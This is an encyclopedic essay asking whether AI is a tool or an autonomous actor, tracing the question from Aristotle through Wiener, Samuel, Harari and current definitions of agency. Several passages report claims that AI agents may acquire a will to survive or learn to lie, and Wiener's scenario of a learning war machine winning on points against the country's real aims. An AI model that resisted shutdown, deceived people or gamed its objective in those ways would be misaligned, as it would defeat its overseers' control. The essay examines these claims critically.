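# AI as an autonomous actor or a tool, and earlier theses of autonomous technology

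## Tools, control and two meanings of autonomy

Most people understand a tool as something that a person picks up for some purpose and then puts down. Many writers now doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) fits that description. The historian Yuval Noah Harari describes AI as the first technology that makes decisions by itself, and people who agree with him tend to conclude that the history of earlier tools is a poor guide to what AI will do. But in the mid-twentieth century, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that technology as a whole already followed its own course, whatever people wanted from it. If Ellul was right, AI can hardly be the first technology to escape human direction, though the two sides mean different things by autonomy.

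The idea of a tool that works by itself is ancient. In *Politics*, Aristotle divides the instruments of a household into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. A slave is likewise a living instrument of his master. Aristotle writes that if every instrument could do its own work, so that the shuttle wove and the plectrum played the lyre unguided, master craftsmen would need no servants and masters would need no slaves. He takes his examples of such instruments from myth, citing the moving statues of Daedalus and the tripods of Hephaestus that entered the assembly of the gods by themselves.

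Readers can reject Aristotle's defence of slavery, to which the passage belongs, and still learn from its assumptions about tools. His self-moving shuttle needs no hand to guide it, but it weaves the cloth its owner wants, "obeying or anticipating the will of others". The look-out man uses his own eyes, judges what he sees and decides when to shout, but Aristotle still counts him as an instrument because he does all of it for the pilot's ends. On this view, a thing that selects its own movements is still a tool unless it has purposes of its own. Karel Čapek's 1920 play, which introduced the word "robot", is about tools that acquire such purposes. Its robots rise up against humans once they have feelings, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* recounts.

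### The instrumental view

The instrumental view is that technology is a neutral means which people understand, control and use for ends of their own. The American political theorist Langdon Winner, who set out to challenge it in the 1970s, broke it into three propositions:

1. People know best what they themselves have made.
2. What people make is under their control.
3. Technology is neutral, and whether it does good or harm depends on how people use it.

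The argument for the first proposition is that someone who designs and assembles a device, such as a clock, knows how its parts fit together and can take them apart again. The clock also would not run if its maker's beliefs about springs and gears were false. The argument for the second is that people design an apparatus to achieve an end they chose beforehand, so control is part of the design. According to the third, all moral credit or blame belongs to the user, such as the person who cuts bread or a throat with a knife.

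All three propositions are ambiguous because it is unclear who "people" are. A car company's engineers understand the engine and most drivers do not, and nobody understands in detail all the technologies that a modern city depends on. Control is ambiguous in the same way. A driver can stop her own car at any moment, but the residents of a town planned for cars have no such control over its traffic. Winner thought that modern conditions had made each proposition doubtful, partly because innovations accumulate and produce results that nobody chose, and partly because people adjust their goals to suit the means available.

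The propositions also depend on one another, but to different degrees. A device can be neutral only if its user controls it, because if it does things the user did not choose, the harm it causes no longer depends only on how it is used. Control requires some knowledge, but less than one might expect, since a driver can steer well enough without being able to name any part of the engine. A gap in people's knowledge of a machine therefore does not by itself show whether they have lost control of it.

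### Self-government and running without an operator

The word "autonomy" combines the Greek words for self and law, and it is fundamentally a political and moral term. Immanuel Kant called a will autonomous when it follows moral laws that it gives itself, and heteronomous when external laws, such as the laws of nature, govern it. Philosophers still treat autonomy in this demanding sense as the basis for responsibility and personhood.

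Engineers use "autonomy" in a much weaker sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, autonomy in robotics is relative to human control and comes in degrees. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its own way round a room is autonomous in steering, but not in deciding whether the room needs cleaning. Anything that bears responsibility must be autonomous in the strong sense, but a machine can be highly autonomous in the weak sense without raising any question of responsibility.

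*(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics* (Funk and Coeckelbergh, 2019) treats "autonomous" as a descriptive term when applied to machines and a normative one when applied to humans. A speaker who calls a robot autonomous is reporting that nobody is steering it, while one who calls a patient autonomous is claiming that her doctors ought to respect her refusal of treatment.

An argument about AI can go wrong by confusing these uses of "autonomy", either by inferring that a machine has goals of its own because nobody controls it, or by inferring that somebody controls it because it has no will or conscience. A lorry rolling downhill with failed brakes has no will, and nobody controls it.

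### One machine, or technology as a whole

Claims about autonomy also differ in what is supposed to be autonomous. Artifact-level autonomy is the capacity of a single machine or program to select actions towards a goal without a person choosing each one. For example, after a homing torpedo is launched, its sensors pick up the noise of a ship's propellers and its steering gear turns it towards the sound, so it follows the ship if the ship changes course. Nobody on the submarine chooses those turns, but people made the other decisions: a navy ordered the weapon, designers fixed what it would steer towards, and an officer decided to fire it.

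System-level autonomy is the alleged condition in which technology as a whole develops by its own requirements, whatever people want. The standard example is a society rebuilt around the car. An ordinary car makes no choices and turns when the driver turns the wheel. Yet as more people bought cars, shops and workplaces moved to where drivers could reach them, houses spread beyond walking distance of either, and people who would rather not drive had to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the worry that cars would change towns among the fears about new technology that proved broadly correct and deeply relevant. It attributes roughly a million deaths a year to human driving, along with pollution, paved land and cities full of parked vehicles. Few people would have chosen all these effects together. The two camps dispute whether this outcome shows a technology following its own requirements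 or only the sum of many decisions by carmakers, planners and voters who could have decided otherwise.

The autonomous technology thesis is any claim that technology in this system-level sense is out of human control. The word "autonomous" keeps some of its political sense here. If human will is the external law that ought to govern technology, then autonomous technology is technology that this law no longer governs. The thesis does not require machines to have minds, and the car example would still work if no machine had ever made a selection.

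A technology can therefore be autonomous at one level and not at the other. The navy that owns the torpedoes can scrap the whole stock next year, even though each one picks its own course. A country would need decades to do without cars, which do only what their drivers make them do. Evidence that a program picks its own steps thus does not show that society would be unable to withdraw it. And people might have lost the practical option of living without AI programs even if every program did exactly what its user told it to.

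### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Developers usually produce it by training rather than by writing out each instruction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a modern model as a network of simple connected units, in which the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The developers choose the data and write the training procedure, but nobody writes down the patterns that the finished model relies on. This already casts doubt on the first of Winner's propositions, because developers do not put in each part of a model as a clockmaker puts in each wheel. A company then combines the model with other software to make a product.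 GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, web access and other components.

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools in a loop. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model proposes a step, such as opening a web page or running code. The surrounding software, which developers call scaffolding, carries out the step and returns the result to the model, which then proposes the next one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose lead writers were Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev, identifies this ability to act as the one important difference between agents and earlier generative models. Its glossary also defines an agent as able to plan, adapt over several uncertain steps and affect its environment "with little to no human oversight".

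The people who build and use an agent largely decide how much oversight it gets. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers mean it to operate without user involvement, and sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user. To separate autonomy from skill, the paper describes one imaginary agent at all five levels, keeping the model, tools and request the same and changing only the user's role. One version might ask permission before each consequential step, while another might finish the task alone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, adds that most AI agents are not fully autonomous and that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. A high score on such a benchmark is evidence of what an agent could do unattended, but not of how often people leave it unattended.

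This seems to support the instrumental view, because people control the degree of independence that they set. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that higher autonomy brings higher risk but is also needed for larger productivity gains, and so development moves towards the riskier systems. If firms hand over more decisions because their competitors have done so, their choice of setting for each agent is free only in name, and they face the kind of pressure that writers on system-level autonomy had in mind.

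### Base rates and reference classes

Much of the practical interest in whether AI is an actor or a tool comes from the use of base rates to estimate risk. A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of comparable past cases, called the reference class. If *k* of the *n* cases in the class had the outcome, the base rate is *k*/*n*. An insurer estimating the chance of a fire in a particular house starts by counting fires in similar houses.

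"Like it" can be defined in several ways. A wooden cottage with an open hearth belongs to the classes of all houses, wooden houses, and wooden houses with open hearths, and fires may be far more common in the narrowest class than in the widest. Narrowing the class makes the past cases more similar to the one at hand, but it also leaves fewer of them, so the rate becomes less certain. If the class is so narrow that it has no past members, *n* is zero and there is no rate.

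Elections and wars have fairly clear reference classes, but AI does not. Someone who groups it with printing, steam power and electricity will arrive at a low base rate for catastrophe, because humanity survived the alarm, disruption and accidents that came with them. Someone who compares it to the arrival of a more capable species in a habitat will be much more worried.

Experts seem to divide along these lines. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their beliefs formed two clusters. People in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster saw AI as comparable to other software, and tended to think that humans could always switch off a misbehaving system and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster thought future AI would be more like a species, and expected sufficiently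 advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation. Across the sample, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Only about one in ten of the people Field approached replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship, so the percentages are weak evidence about the profession. The correlation among the beliefs is more interesting, although it doesn't establish whether seeing AI as an agent causes people's worry or results from it.

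Calling AI unprecedented denies that it has a reference class. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) responds this way to a critic who appealed to the history of technology, saying that the present is a "clearly unprecedented" time. But the same passage also infers from the problems technology caused in the past that more capable technology will probably cause bigger ones, and that inference fails too if the past is no guide.

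Every new technology is unprecedented in some respect. Aircraft were new, but insurers still learned something from ships. A base rate drawn from earlier technologies is weakened when a new feature bears on the outcome in question. A machine's selection of its own actions is plausibly such a feature, assuming that earlier technologies turned out tolerably because people could see what their tools were doing and correct them, an assumption Ellul denied.

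The question therefore has two parts: whether people controlled earlier technology, and whether a machine that selects its own actions changes the answer. If people controlled their earlier tools but cannot control AI agents, humanity's record of surviving earlier technology comes from the wrong class of cases and offers little reassurance about AI. If technology had slipped out of control long before AI, the record already includes uncontrolled technologies that humanity has so far survived. That makes it a better guide to AI, unless a program pursuing a goal can do a kind of damage that a car-dependent city cannot.

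## The claim that AI is the first technology to decide for itself

Harari set out his argument in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview about the book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, he said that no earlier technology could make decisions and create new ideas by itself. He said that AI can decide whom to bomb, which an atom bomb could not do. He added that AI might invent financial devices that no human understands, let alone knows how to regulate.

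Harari also observes, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, that Gutenberg's printing press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it, let alone a new holy book. At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, he said that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or to murder someone, whereas AI is "a knife that can decide by itself" (transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, 2026). He was adapting the favourite example of those who hold the instrumental view.

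Harari called AI a tool before he began contrasting tools with agents. In September 2023 he told a London audience that AI was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", according to Taylor (2023), *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. He also wrote of "new AI tools" in an essay for *The Economist*, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. The later post for Barnes & Noble denies that AI is a tool. His main evidence stayed the same, including the atom bomb and the printing press, so he seems to have changed what he means by "tool". In 2023 a tool could make decisions, as Aristotle's look-out man did for his pilot, but later nothing that made decisions counted as one. Calling AI an agent adds to the claim that it makes decisions only if an agent also has ends of its own, and Harari would have to show separately that AI has them.

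### The four premises

Harari doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. No earlier technology made decisions or produced ideas.
2. AI does both.
3. Decisions about the use of AI therefore no longer rest with people alone.
4. Earlier technologies are therefore a poor guide to what AI will do.

Premise 1 is a universal claim about history, so a single counterexample refutes it. The homing torpedo looks like one, since it picks its own turns. Early computers may be another. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man*, Burck (1964) told readers of *Fortune* that a computer can make choices because of an instruction called a conditional transfer, which sends a program down one path or another. Harari could reply that neither case is a decision in the sense he intends, but he then has to keep to that sense in premise 2. If following one path rather than another because of incoming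 data counts as deciding, AI decides, but so did many older machines. If deciding requires more, such as weighing reasons, premise 1 is easier to believe but premise 2 is harder to establish.

Premise 2 needs evidence from tests of actual systems and a criterion for what makes an output a decision or an idea. At Davos, Harari said the last four years had shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and that AIs had learned to lie. He named no experiment, and the claim that AI agents can acquire a will to survive is much stronger than the claim that they can choose between options.

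Premise 3 is about organisations, and no laboratory test can settle it. The evidence would be records of who authorised a system to act, who could overrule it, and whether anyone did. Harari's main illustration is the company. The law already treats a corporation as a person that can own property and sue, but human executives, shareholders or trustees make its decisions. Harari expects that AIs will soon be able to run a corporation without them. This forecast depends on a human choice, because a legislature would first have to recognise the AI as a legal person. Harari put the question to the leaders in his audience for that reason. He worries that one country will grant recognition and leave the others to choose between admitting AI-run firms and cutting themselves off from its markets. The decisive choice would still be a human one, but people in one country would have made it for those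 in the others.

Harari makes exceptions to premise 4, since two of his own arguments draw on the history of technology. In his 2023 talk he conceded that steam engines and aeroplanes had set off similar warnings and that "in the end it was okay", but said that "in the end" is not good enough. Industrial societies had gone through a century or more of failed experiments, in which he included European imperialism, communism and Nazism, and humanity might not survive another round. He also told Edwards that AI could repeat the Industrial Revolution "on steroids", with a few countries dominating the rest.

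They fit with a narrower version of premise 4. History might be a good guide to how badly people handle a powerful invention, but not to whether they recover from their mistakes. To defend this narrower premise, Harari would need to show that past recoveries depended on the machines making no decisions. He also gives a different reason, speed. In the 2023 talk, he likened present AI to an amoeba that could become a Tyrannosaurus within 10 or 20 years, too quickly for people to adapt. Speed would be a problem even if AI never decided anything, because a passive technology that spread fast enough would leave people just as little time.

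### Deciding, producing ideas and learning

Harari usually mentions deciding, inventing and learning together, but a machine can do any one of them without the others. The torpedo decides when to turn but doesn't learn or invent. In the musical dice games of the eighteenth century, players threw dice to pick bars of music from a table, and this procedure produced new minuets without having any aim. A program can learn to estimate house prices from past sales while its user makes every decision to buy.

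The contrasts he draws therefore support different claims, since the printing press cannot produce new text and the bomb and the knife cannot choose. None of the three examples is about learning, which may matter most for control because a machine that keeps changing after its makers test it may stop behaving as it did in the test.

The knife example also conflates selecting an end with selecting the means to it. A torpedo selects the means to an end that somebody gave it, while a knife that chose between salad and murder would be selecting the end. When an AI agent picks which web page to open during a user's errand, that is evidence that it selects means, but hardly any evidence that it selects ends.

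Another of Harari's examples is an extreme case of the first kind. In an interview with the podcaster Rich Roll, which The Singju Post transcribed, he imagined a coffee machine that invents a drink, names it "Bestpresso" and pours its owner a cup without being asked. He said such a machine is "really an AI". It produces an idea and acts on it, and it does so because its owner would probably like the result. Aristotle's self-moving instruments also anticipated the will of others. Harari also said that an AI is "by definition" something whose development nobody can predict. That definition excludes anything predictable, but it doesn't show that the products companies now sell as AI are unpredictable.

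### Lovelace's objection and Turing's answer

Before anyone had built a computer, people argued about whether machines could originate anything. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had no pretensions to originate anything, and that it could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Her remark is about producing ideas, and it makes what the machine can do depend on what its programmer knows.

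The British mathematician Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that proposed testing a machine by whether an interrogator could tell its typed answers from a person's. He considered two versions of the objection. The first was that a machine never does anything really new, and he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching. The second was that a machine can never take people by surprise, and he answered that machines surprised him all the time, often because he had calculated carelessly what they would do.

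Surprise is weak evidence of originality, since dice surprise people too. Turing expected his critics to object similarly that his surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and did the machine no credit. His more important point was that people can know a fact without knowing all its consequences, though he thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume otherwise. A student can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, and those rules determine whether White can force a win from the opening position, but no player knows the answer. Similarly, a programmer can know every instruction in a program and not know what it will do. Even if Lovelace is right that a machine only follows orders, its results may still surprise the person who gave the orders.

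In *Can Machines Think*, one of Turing's early critics listed what the proposed machine was supposed to do. The list has separate entries for making decisions, achieving a purpose, learning by rewards and punishments, and obeying commands. Turing's machine was thus meant to both decide and obey, which Harari's contrast between agents and tools does not allow for.

### Butler's machines that decide nothing

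The English writer Samuel Butler feared that machines would come to dominate humans, a fear that did not depend on machines being original. In 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, he published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were evolving much faster than animals or plants, and that people were doing the work of natural selection by building each generation better than the last. In time, humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, well fed but subordinate. Butler called for the destruction of every machine. He wrote that if people objected that they could no longer manage without machines, this proved their servitude had already begun.

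In Butler's 1863 letter, steam engines gain power over people without choosing anything, because people need them, tend them and keep improving them. Butler was worried about the autonomy of the system as a whole, and the same worry could also apply to a railway network. The letter may be at least partly satirical. Its argument about dependence does not rely on its analogy with evolution, which is loose because a species cannot decide to stop evolving the way a railway company can decide to stop buying locomotives.

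### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*, 1960

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied Butler's fear to machines that choose. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that Butler's machines involved only power, while the newer ones had "a certain degree of thinking and communication". He rejected both the premise and the inference of the popular argument that nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, and that people can therefore step in and change its course at any time.

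His main evidence was a program that played checkers (draughts) on an IBM computer. The simplest game-playing program gives each possible move a score, such as

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

where each *x* measures one feature of the resulting position, such as the advantage in pieces or the freedom to move them, and each *w* is a weight for how much that feature matters. The program plays the move with the highest score. If the weights never change, its style is rigid and an opponent can learn to exploit it. A learning program stops from time to time, examines the record of past games, works out which weights go best with winning and continues with those. Suppose one move gains a piece and costs two units of mobility, while another gains no piece and adds two units of mobility. With weights of 3 for pieces and 1 for mobility, the moves score 1 and 2, and the program plays the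 second. If experience raises the weight for pieces to 5, the scores become 3 and 2 and it plays the first. Nobody has told it to change its mind about that position.

Wiener reported that such a program could beat the person who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, although it was still clumsy in the endgame. He concluded that learning machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers.

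The danger Wiener saw was mostly one of timing. Given long enough, people may be able to understand any machine they build, but they may not understand it until it has finished its task. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. A working off switch is of little use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. In Wiener's example, an owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener also thought it likely that armies would use learning machines to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Armies would have to train the machines on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine could win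 on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener had therefore described, in 1960, a machine that would decide when to use the bomb, which Harari says cannot choose its own target.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who programmed the checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Unless it malfunctions, he argued, its output contains only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to show are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Anyone who thought otherwise, he wrote, believed either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

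Samuel's own research makes it unclear what "put in" means. The abstract of his paper on the program reports that it learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He had given it the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features whose correct weights, and even their signs, were unknown. That is, he put in the *x*s and a method for finding the *w*s. If "put in" includes whatever follows from the method, he put in the *w*s too, and the slogan is true of any program that works properly. If it means that the programmer knew what would come out, the slogan was false for his own program. Wiener needed only the point that the programmer did not know what would come out, because an operator who doesn't know what a machine is about to do cannot correct it in time.

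Samuel was more convincing about the will, but most of Wiener's case does not require the machine to have one. The bottle factory pursues exactly the goal its owner gave it, and the owner suffers because he specified it badly. Wiener advised making sure that the purpose in the machine is the one people really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intentions" describes the same situation from the programmer's side, since a programmer can specify the main goal without foreseeing the smaller ones the machine derives from it.

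Wiener went further in one passage, writing that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He argued that clever Greek slaves must often have directed their Roman masters. The analogy assumes that the slave has wishes of his own. Samuel denied that machines have any, and a checkers program gives no evidence of them.

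Harari in effect accepts the second half of Samuel's dilemma. At Davos he answered the complaint that AI is glorified autocomplete, which only predicts the next word, by asking his listeners whether they knew where the next word in their own minds came from. If people don't choose their thoughts either, the fact that a machine produces its output mechanically is no reason to deny that it thinks. This argument may be right, but it does not show that any machine wants to survive. Even the experts in Field's survey who share his view of AI were speaking of future systems when they predicted a drive for self-preservation.

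Two decades after the exchange, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and regretted that Wiener had not lived to see how much good computers did. But Samuel also noted that people had mainly used computers to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener envisioned was still not fully realised. These observations are a reason to discount the verdict, because Wiener had warned about machines that learn and act faster than people can intervene, and the good record of computers up to 1981 came mostly from other kinds of machines.

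## What it takes for a machine to decide or to act

Harari's argument depends on a sense of "decide" that covers AI but excludes the homing torpedo. Engineers, philosophers and biologists have proposed several tests for whether a thing acts or merely moves, and the tests give different results even for ordinary machines. This section applies each test to the same three machines. The first is a thermostat, which turns a heater on when the room is colder than the set point, the target value that a feedback controller is built to maintain, and off when it is warmer. The second is a traditional chess program, which searches through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the most promising move, but learns nothing during the game. The third is an AI agent carrying out a task such as booking a train ticket.

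Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook of 1995 defines an agent very loosely, as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. All three machines meet this definition, and so does a doorbell. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) complain that most such definitions rely on undefined terms. The textbook's definition uses the word "acting", so it is little help in determining whether a machine acts.

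### Purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offered a way to attribute purposes to machines without attributing minds to them. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's failed wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

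Rosenblueth and his co-authors considered only an object's inputs and outputs and ignored its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if someone can interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. They said that not all machines qualify. A clock runs in an orderly way but does not move toward any final state. A gun has a use, but a person can fire it at random. Their example of an intrinsically purposeful machine was a torpedo that seeks its target.

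On their account, purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls what the object does next. For a thermostat the error is

*e* = *s* − *T*

where *s* is the set point and *T* is the temperature of the room. With a set point of 20°C and a room at 17°C, the error is 3 degrees and the heater runs. The heat raises *T* and shrinks *e*, and the heater stops when *e* reaches zero. If somebody opens a window, the error returns and the heater starts again. An ordinary clock that runs slow has no mechanism that responds to its being slow.

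The account also explains how correction can fail. A machine that overcorrects as it chases a moving light will swing past the light, overcorrect the other way, and swing wider each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

The philosopher Richard Taylor, in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), objected that this conception makes purpose trivial. If behaviour is purposeful whenever someone can interpret it as heading for a final relation to another object, almost everything qualifies. If a stone rolls down a hill and stops against a wall, an observer could call the wall its goal.

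Rosenblueth and colleagues had already partly conceded the point by calling their own definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless". To be more precise, they reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by error, meaning how far the object is from its goal. A homing torpedo passes this narrower test because it turns when the ship changes course. The stone fails because it would not turn if someone moved the wall while it was rolling.

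A thermostat still passes the narrower test, which also seems to exclude some human purposes. A woman can spend an hour searching her house for keys she left at work. She has a purpose, but no signal from the keys guides her search. In their reply to Taylor, Rosenblueth and Wiener imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make whether a human driver or mechanical sensors and controls guided it. The car's movements may not differ in any important way, but a human driver could have formed his plan the night before, with no man in sight, and that part of his purpose would not be visible in the chase.

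All three machines pass the feedback test, the thermostat most clearly. The chess program fits less well, because its "error" is only an estimate of how far the position is from a win, which it recalculates after each of its opponent's moves. The AI agent checks the result of each step against the errand.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control it, and that nobody has to find a further mental state inside. He used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals and would do whatever served those goals.

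Dung (2024), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses this idea for the lowest level of his account and gives a chess program as an example. A human opponent cannot follow the program's calculations, but can predict that it will capture an undefended queen by assuming that it is trying to win. A pocket calculator does not qualify. It does not keep seeking out or maintaining any state, so assuming that its goal is to get sums right does not improve predictions of what it will do.

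The thermostat falls between these cases. Unlike the calculator, it maintains a state against disturbances. However, saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees helps us predict hardly anything beyond what we could predict from knowing that it closes a circuit below 20 degrees. The AI agent passes this test easily, since its user expects it to look for another train when the first is full and could not predict this by tracing billions of weights.

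One worry is that this makes agency depend on the observer's ignorance, because someone who could trace every calculation would not need to mention goals. Dung answers that the patterns in the behaviour are objective and the stance is only a way of noticing them. But a pattern in what a system actually does can still be an accident. A rock can happen to be the right size to block a pipe. To distinguish it from a plumber who stops the water, one needs to know what each would do if the pipe were wider.

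### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A firm would set another price if it learned that its customers were more sensitive to prices. A rock, which the paper uses as an example, is not an agent under this definition because it would stay the same size.

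They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese lies in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. Its chance of getting the cheese if it sets off to the right is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

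and its chance if it sets off to the left is 0.30, so it goes right. Suppose the ice gets worse and *p* falls to 0.25. Setting off to the right now gives only 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30, and setting off to the left gives 0.70. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the ice will therefore set off to the left in order to slide right.

An experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. This shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

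Replacing a thermostat's heater with a cooler would cause a similar reversal. If the room is at 17°C and the set point is 20°C, the thermostat switches the cooler on. The room falls to 16°C, the error grows to 4 degrees, and the cooler stays on. The room keeps getting colder until the cooler reaches its limit. The thermostat's rule worked only because switching the device on used to warm the room, and the thermostat cannot change the rule.

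The example is a little unfair because the swap is secret, and a person who flicked the switch without knowing about it would also cool the room at first. Kenton and colleagues therefore look for adaptation only after the system has had a chance to learn of the change, from instructions or repeated trials. A person would then adapt, but the thermostat would not, however many cold nights it ran.

They add that the thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat therefore counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. Samuel made a similar point to Wiener when he said that any intentions in a machine come from its programmer. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about programs that learn from rewards. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because it stays fixed once training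 ends.

The chess program fails for the same reason as the thermostat. If a tournament declared that the player who gives checkmate loses, the program would keep giving checkmate until someone rewrote it. AI agents are harder to classify, and Kenton and colleagues were writing before companies sold agents built on language models. An agent's model weights also usually stay fixed during a task, but the results of earlier steps become part of the model's input, so its behaviour can still change. Suppose a booking site has swapped the functions of its "confirm" and "cancel" buttons. An agent that received a cancellation notice and then pressed the other button would have adapted, at least for as long as the notice stayed in its input. Experimenters can test whether a given agent does this, and the result may vary between models and tasks.

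### Norms of its own

Barandiaran and colleagues set three conditions for agency that most machines fail. An agent must define its own boundary with its surroundings, rather than rely on an observer to draw it. It must actively change how it interacts with those surroundings. It must also regulate that interaction by norms that come from its own organisation.

Their examples show why they require all three conditions. A gas in a container has no boundary except the container. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standards, but the mother produces the warmth. The body of a person with Parkinson's disease produces a tremor, but the tremor follows no norm of the person's. A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition. It builds and repairs itself, powers its own movement, and will die if it regulates that movement badly. The risk of death gives it a standard of success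 that does not come from an observer. A planet has no such standard, since it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity.

Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that only satisfy norms imposed from outside, such as a program that optimises a function somebody else fixed. This rules out the thermostat, the chess program and the AI agent. The householder sets the thermostat to 20 degrees, and a freezing house does not harm it. Losing a game does nothing to a chess program. The AI agent gets its task from a user and its training targets from its developer, and a failed booking does not threaten the processes that keep the program running.

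Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, so the exclusion does not depend on chemistry. A program that had to earn the money for its own computing, and stopped running when the money ran out, would come closer to meeting their conditions. Still, their test suits biology better than questions of control. Wiener's bottle factory, for example, ruins its owner though it has nothing at stake itself. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledge that their definition will not fit every legitimate use of the word "agent".

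### Agency in degrees

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions rather than setting a single cutoff. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is, so the same ability rates higher in a physical environment than in a simulated one. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly, through breaking a goal into many subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle.

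They rate four systems. AlphaGo plays the board game Go and is the most like a chess program. Waymo's car drives itself. ChatGPT-3.5 only produces text, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model since surpassed by newer ones, could also operate software tools.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
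| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same score for autonomy. Both carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, though a person still starts and stops them. They differ in whether their actions have effects outside a game, how complicated their goals are, and how many kinds of task they can do. These differences are therefore better support for the view that AI agents are a new kind of thing than the fact that nobody chooses each step.

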